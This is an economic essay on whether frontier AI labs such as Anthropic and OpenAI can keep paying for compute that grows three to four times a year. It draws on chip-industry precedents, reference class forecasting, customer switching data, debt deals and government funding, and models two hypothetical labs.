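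*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's annual rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. But OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even a full year at its August rate would leave it about $10 billion short of that bill, before salaries. Split equally, the bill would come to $50 a year each for a billion users, or $500 million each for a hundred customers.

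OpenAI's longer-term plans are similar in scale to Anthropic's. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, put OpenAI's plans at $750 billion in September, before Anthropic reported its latest, much larger total.

Google DeepMind is funded differently because its parent company, Alphabet, can pay for research out of advertising and cloud sales. A lab like this can lose money on its models for as long as its parent is willing to support it. Outsiders don't know how much DeepMind costs to run, because Google also uses its data centres for many other purposes.

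### How fast is research spending growing?

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of growth in compute spending. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At 4x per year, costs increase tenfold in about 20 months. OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year. These figures include compute for serving customers, so research spending could have grown somewhat faster or slower, but it probably still grew much faster than chip research effort, which grew 7 percent a year.

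Using AI to do research may not reduce this bill. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles effective labour while compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the speed of progress, the lab has to double its research compute too, because researchers with more ideas need more experiments to test them. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose AI becomes better at research therefore has a strong incentive to buy more compute. The exponents are uncertain, but the incentive exists whenever research needs both ideas and experiments.

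So far, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute costs:

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 172% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

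The share rose again in the third quarter, when compute costs grew by 78 percent and revenue by 47 percent. Anthropic blames expensive short-term rentals, which made up about half of its compute bill. It expects to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity, so part of the increase may be temporary.

Compute spending can't quadruple every year for much longer. At that rate, Anthropic would be spending about $630 billion a year by late 2028 and $2.5 trillion by late 2029. Epoch AI estimates global capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

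But the growth is unlikely to stop in the next twelve months. Anthropic spent roughly $21 billion to $22 billion on compute in the year to September 2026, assuming its spending in the last quarter of 2025 was between that of the quarters before and after. It has already committed to spending more than three times as much the following year. To keep compute at 58 percent of revenue, it would need about $120 billion in revenue that year. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue was $80 billion by the end of October.

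## How far do the chip cases apply to frontier AI?

Anthropic's managers can forecast next year's revenue from what they know about their own models and customers. Psychologists call this the inside view, and it tends to make forecasts too optimistic. To take the outside view, the managers would set aside those details and look at how similar ventures turned out.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked on a school curriculum in Israel with a team that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A colleague asked the team's expert about comparable projects, and the expert recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had given up. The others had all taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

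Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations in 1979, and Dan Lovallo and Kahneman developed them in 2003. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, applied the method to transport projects in three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
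2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Transport planners have plenty of data on past projects. On average, rail projects cost 45 percent more and carried 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast, so a planner knows roughly how much to adjust a new forecast.

### Eight cases from one industry

The chip record has too few cases to support the second step. It includes three successes (early integrated circuits, EUV and TSMC's factories) and five abandoned projects. Even if these eight were a fair and independent sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent.

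They aren't independent. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild to found Intel, Intel paid for early EUV research, and TSMC now makes its best chips with EUV machines. Intel, TSMC and Samsung backed both EUV and the larger wafers. If *n* cases are all correlated with one another by *ρ*, they carry as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With eight cases and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two.

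Recent chip results are even less useful as evidence about AI, because AI spending helped produce them. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, now supplies most of TSMC's revenue, and ASML's record sales come from the same boom. Because AI labs' spending is part of that revenue, TSMC's ability to pay for its factories doesn't show that the labs will be able to pay their own bills. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) quotes a remark that paying for AI compute "requires revenue from end customers", which applies to the whole supply chain. The EUV deal of 2012 and Apple's early orders at TSMC are better evidence because they came before the AI boom.

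A vivid success such as EUV can also lead people to overlook the statistics. Collins, in *The outside view*, describes an experiment in which people considered a treatment that worked 30 percent of the time. Only 7 percent chose it after reading about a patient it had not helped, but 78 percent did after reading about one it had.

In an interview quoted by Conversable Economist (2023), Kahneman advised picking more than one reference class and thinking harder if they disagree, as they do here. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100 percent a year. A forecaster who relied on that class in 2025 would have badly underestimated both OpenAI and Anthropic. One who relied on railways would expect demand to fall far short of the builders' forecasts.

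Drug companies are another possible comparison, since they spend heavily on research before they sell anything. Anthropic spent more on research and development in the first half of 2026 than Merck, Pfizer or Eli Lilly did, according to R&D World. But a patent keeps copies of a drug off the market for years, while an AI lab's lead over its rivals may last only months.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the right reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. The chip cases are therefore more useful for showing which conditions made funding possible than for estimating the odds. Frontier AI meets only some of those conditions.

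| | Early integrated circuits | EUV lithography | TSMC | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct buyers | US government and its contractors | A handful of chipmakers | Ten customers supply 78% of revenue | Anthropic's five largest supply about 25%; OpenAI has over a billion users |
| Final demand | Narrow until about 1965, then broad | Chip users worldwide | Phone and computer users, and increasingly AI | Broad at OpenAI; mostly businesses at Anthropic |
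| Growth of research cost | No separate figures | About 13% a year at ASML since 2014 | 23% in 2025 | Compute spending grows 3 to 4 times a year |
| Buyers' commitment | Weapons programmes lasting years | Five-year research pledges and advance orders | Large repeat orders; guarantees undisclosed | Often little or no notice |
| Substitutes | Separate transistors, much cheaper at first | Older machines with many more steps | Samsung and Intel | Rival labs and open models |
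| Outside finance | Research contracts and owners' money | Some public money, but mostly ASML's own profits | None on balance | $141 billion from Anthropic's investors, plus loans |

### Customers with somewhere else to go

A chipmaker that rejects ASML's price has to use older machines, but an AI lab's customer can turn to another lab, which limits what even a very rich customer will pay. Suppose the best model is worth $1 billion a year to a drug company, and a rival's model is worth $900 million a year and costs $50 million. The company would be $850 million better off with the rival's model, so it will pay at most $150 million for the best one. Assuming that it would pay the full $1 billion would overestimate the lab's revenue from this customer more than sixfold.

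Competition also raises the total cost of research, because AI customers support several labs doing similar work. ASML's customers ended up paying for only one EUV programme. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for about 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections (PYMNTS, *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*). Three sellers can sometimes keep prices well above cost, but less easily than a single seller can.

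How readily customers switch is less clear. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and can see what its clients buy, has published mixed evidence. *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers came from another AI supplier, and that 52 percent of businesses using either Anthropic or OpenAI use both. But *Anthropic's breakout month* found that businesses were mostly adding Anthropic and keeping OpenAI. Each lab was losing about 4 percent of its business customers a month.

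At that rate, 39 percent of the original customers would leave within a year, and only 9 percent would remain after five years, the length of the chipmakers' pledges to ASML. These figures count businesses rather than spending, and the biggest spenders may be more loyal. Still, a customer that already pays two labs can move most of its work from one to the other in an afternoon without cancelling anything.

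### Who makes the long promises?

Intel, an ASML customer, promised ASML five years of research money and advance orders. In AI, long-term commitments mostly go from labs to their suppliers, rather than from customers to labs. Businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's description of its revenue as "primarily consumption-based".

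Lenders have accepted this. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and Campbell Hutcheson has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. In the largest deal, for $34.5 billion, a company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from the sale of these chips, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt.

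The interest rates suggest how risky lenders think the debt is. Lenders charge 5.75 percent on a $24 billion portion that Broadcom supports and 8.5 percent on a $4.5 billion portion that it doesn't. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise saves at most that much, because the higher rate also reflects that the unsupported lenders are repaid last.

This arrangement gives chip suppliers some of the security that Intel's orders gave ASML, but it doesn't create customers for AI. If demand disappoints, Broadcom has to pay out just as its sales are falling. The chipmakers that backed EUV had large businesses selling chips to the public, and those businesses didn't depend on EUV.

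### Faster costs and faster sales

Chip research effort grew by about 7 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling annually. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI because the chip figure mostly covers a mature industry, and new industries can grow much faster. Sales of integrated circuits, for example, roughly doubled every year from 1962 to 1968.

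AI sales have grown even faster than that. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose fiftyfold in just over two and a half years, from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. Sales grew far more slowly in every chip case, which is the best reason to doubt that the chip industry's limits apply to AI.

The growth is much less certain to last. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third, according to Nolan. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but Anthropic expects its growth to slow.

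Labs can also sell one model to many industries. A model that already helps programmers may help a bank or a law firm with little new research, so the number of buyers can grow faster than research costs. PYMNTS reports that 95 percent of financial firms make broad or embedded use of newer AI in their data and technology work, and that 80 percent expect to spend more over the next year. Integrated circuits had the same advantage, which is how they spread from missiles to calculators. But it only helps a lab that sells to those industries, and for now 1 percent of customers provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

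### When a lab is its own customer

Labs use their own models to do research, so a good model is valuable to them even if nobody outside buys it. Chipmakers benefited from their own products in a similar but weaker way, since engineers design new chips on computers that contain older ones. AI may soon speed up its own development much more than chips did. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its November filing that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

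This value doesn't arrive as cash, so it can't pay a supplier. It can reduce the amount of research compute a lab has to buy. Under Tadepalli's model, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, a lab whose AI multiplies effective labour by *a* can keep its current pace with

*a*^(−0.55/0.45)

times as much compute. Doubling effective labour reduces the compute needed to 43 percent, which would save $17 billion a year on a $30 billion bill. The real saving would be smaller because the AI doing the research also runs on compute.

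A lab would get this saving only if it accepted its current pace of research. Its rivals are also using their models to speed up research, so competition will probably push most labs to use the gain to progress faster instead.

### Two imaginary labs

The funding condition shows how much a growing customer base matters. Two hypothetical labs, Narrow and Broad, start out identical, with figures close to Anthropic's in autumn 2026. Each has revenue of $70 billion a year and keeps 55 percent of it after costs other than research compute. Each spends $30 billion a year on research compute and has $200 billion in reserve from investors and lenders.

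At both labs, each buyer spends 25 percent more every year, the middle of You and Bye's range for mature technology giants. Narrow keeps the same buyers. Broad's number of buyers grows by a factor of 2.4 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.2 in the third, then stays at 4.6 times the original number. Its revenue therefore triples in the first year, doubles in the second, grows by 50 percent in the third and grows by 25 percent a year after that. You and Bye sketch roughly this path for an AI industry that matures like other industries.

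If research costs double every year, the result is as follows:

| Year | Research cost ($ billion) | Narrow can pay ($ billion) | Broad can pay ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 39 | 39 |
| 1 | 60 | 48 | 116 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 231 |
| 3 | 240 | 75 | 347 |
| 4 | 480 | 94 | 433 |
| 5 | 960 | 117 | 541 |

Narrow runs short in the first year and has used up its reserve by the third. Broad can pay its own way until the fourth year and, if it saves its earlier surpluses, runs out of money in the sixth. With research costs growing at a rate *g* and spending per buyer at *h*, multiplying the number of buyers by *w* delays the shortfall by

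ln *w* / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))

years, provided that the new buyers arrive before it. Here the delay is about 3.2 years. If a lab doubled its effective labour once by using its own models, the bill would fall to 43 percent at best, which would delay the shortfall by up to 1.8 years.

Other growth rates for research costs change the picture a great deal:

| Research costs | Narrow runs short | Narrow's reserve is gone | Broad runs short | Broad's reserve is gone |
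|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 50% a year | Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 13 |
| Double | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| Triple | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Quadruple | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 1 | Year 2 |

If costs quadruple, as Anthropic's compute spending has been doing, a broad market hardly helps, and both labs run out of money in the second year. If costs grow by 50 percent, a broad market makes the money last many years longer. The number of customers therefore matters most once growth in research costs has slowed.

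More money from investors wouldn't change this result much. With costs doubling, increasing Narrow's reserve from $200 billion to $400 billion would make it last only one more year. Investors would probably also leave earlier than the table assumes, since they can do the same calculation.

The assumption that each buyer spends only 25 percent more a year may be too pessimistic. Anthropic's existing customers recently increased their spending about ninefold in a year. If its buyers doubled their spending every year, Narrow would never run short, even with costs doubling. But after five years it would need revenue of $2.2 trillion, or $22 billion from each of a hundred buyers.

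Narrow also needn't close if it runs short of money. It could limit the growth of its research budget to 25 percent a year, in line with its revenue, and continue indefinitely. That is still about twice as fast as ASML's research costs have grown. A lab that has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of compute would find it much harder to slow its spending like this.

### Could governments fill the gap?

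A government could act as a buyer of last resort, one that keeps buying when other customers won't. The US government came close to this role for integrated circuits in 1962, but its known spending on frontier models has been tiny. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic spends $200 million on compute in less than two days at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for $1, whereas missile builders had paid many times the price of ordinary parts for their first chips.

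Even if public purchases have grown tenfold since then, to $8 billion, they would not cover one quarter of Anthropic's compute. A determined government could pay much more. At its peak in 1966, during the Apollo programme, NASA received about 4.4 percent of US federal spending. The same share today would be roughly $300 billion a year, more than three times the roughly $90 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI together are spending on compute. If their spending kept tripling every year, though, it would exceed $300 billion in just over a year, or in less than two years if it doubled annually instead.

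Governments have reasons to pay that companies lack. China is funding its own EUV machines and Japan is funding Rapidus without expecting an early profit. A government that saw AI as decisive in war might accept very high costs, and it would then base its budget on its rivals' efforts instead of commercial returns. The military had no such reason to keep doubling its demand for electronics in the 1960s.

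But a government is a risky customer to depend on. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it could lose revenue because of official actions and attitudes towards it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the other risks. Chip suppliers in the 1960s sold to many separate programmes and were free to look for commercial customers. A government that paid for most of a lab's research might insist on keeping the best models for itself, leaving the lab with no other buyer for them.

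### The case for and against the comparison

Nathan Lambert predicts a split market, with a few customers paying large premiums for the best models. The market for early integrated circuits was similar. Missile builders paid high prices for a product that most customers didn't want, and suppliers learned to make it cheaply by filling their orders. AI labs could use premium customers in the same way. A supplier can also manage with very few direct buyers, as TSMC does. According to Campbell Hutcheson's evidence, lenders will put up tens of billions of dollars before the revenue exists, which no chip supplier in the 1960s could have expected.

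The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) argue in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* that AI is a financial bubble. They write that the gap between the industry's spending and its returns has widened, and that the revenue needed to close it looks implausibly large. They expect investors to lose patience. If they are right that a market with a billion users is unlikely to cover this spending, a lab with a hundred customers is even less likely to be able to pay for research on this scale.

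Their argument is stronger against the investors' hopes than against the research itself. They had already called AI a bubble in October 2025, and by their own account AI companies' shares had risen by more than 25 percent since then. Anthropic's customers now cover its running costs, so a crash would probably slow its research without ending it. But a crash would harm a lab that had committed to buying compute years ahead much more than it would have harmed ASML, which had profits from older machines.

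Much depends on whether each new level of AI capability brings its own wave of adoption or demand for AI as a whole levels off, a question You and Bye raise. The chip industry could raise its research budget for decades because people kept inventing uses for new chips. AI has had two waves of adoption so far. The first came when ChatGPT reached the general public, which took OpenAI from $28 million of revenue in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. The second came from coding agents at the end of 2025 and has brought in far more money. Much of that money comes from programmers and their employers, a much smaller group than ChatGPT's users but one that still includes many thousands of firms.
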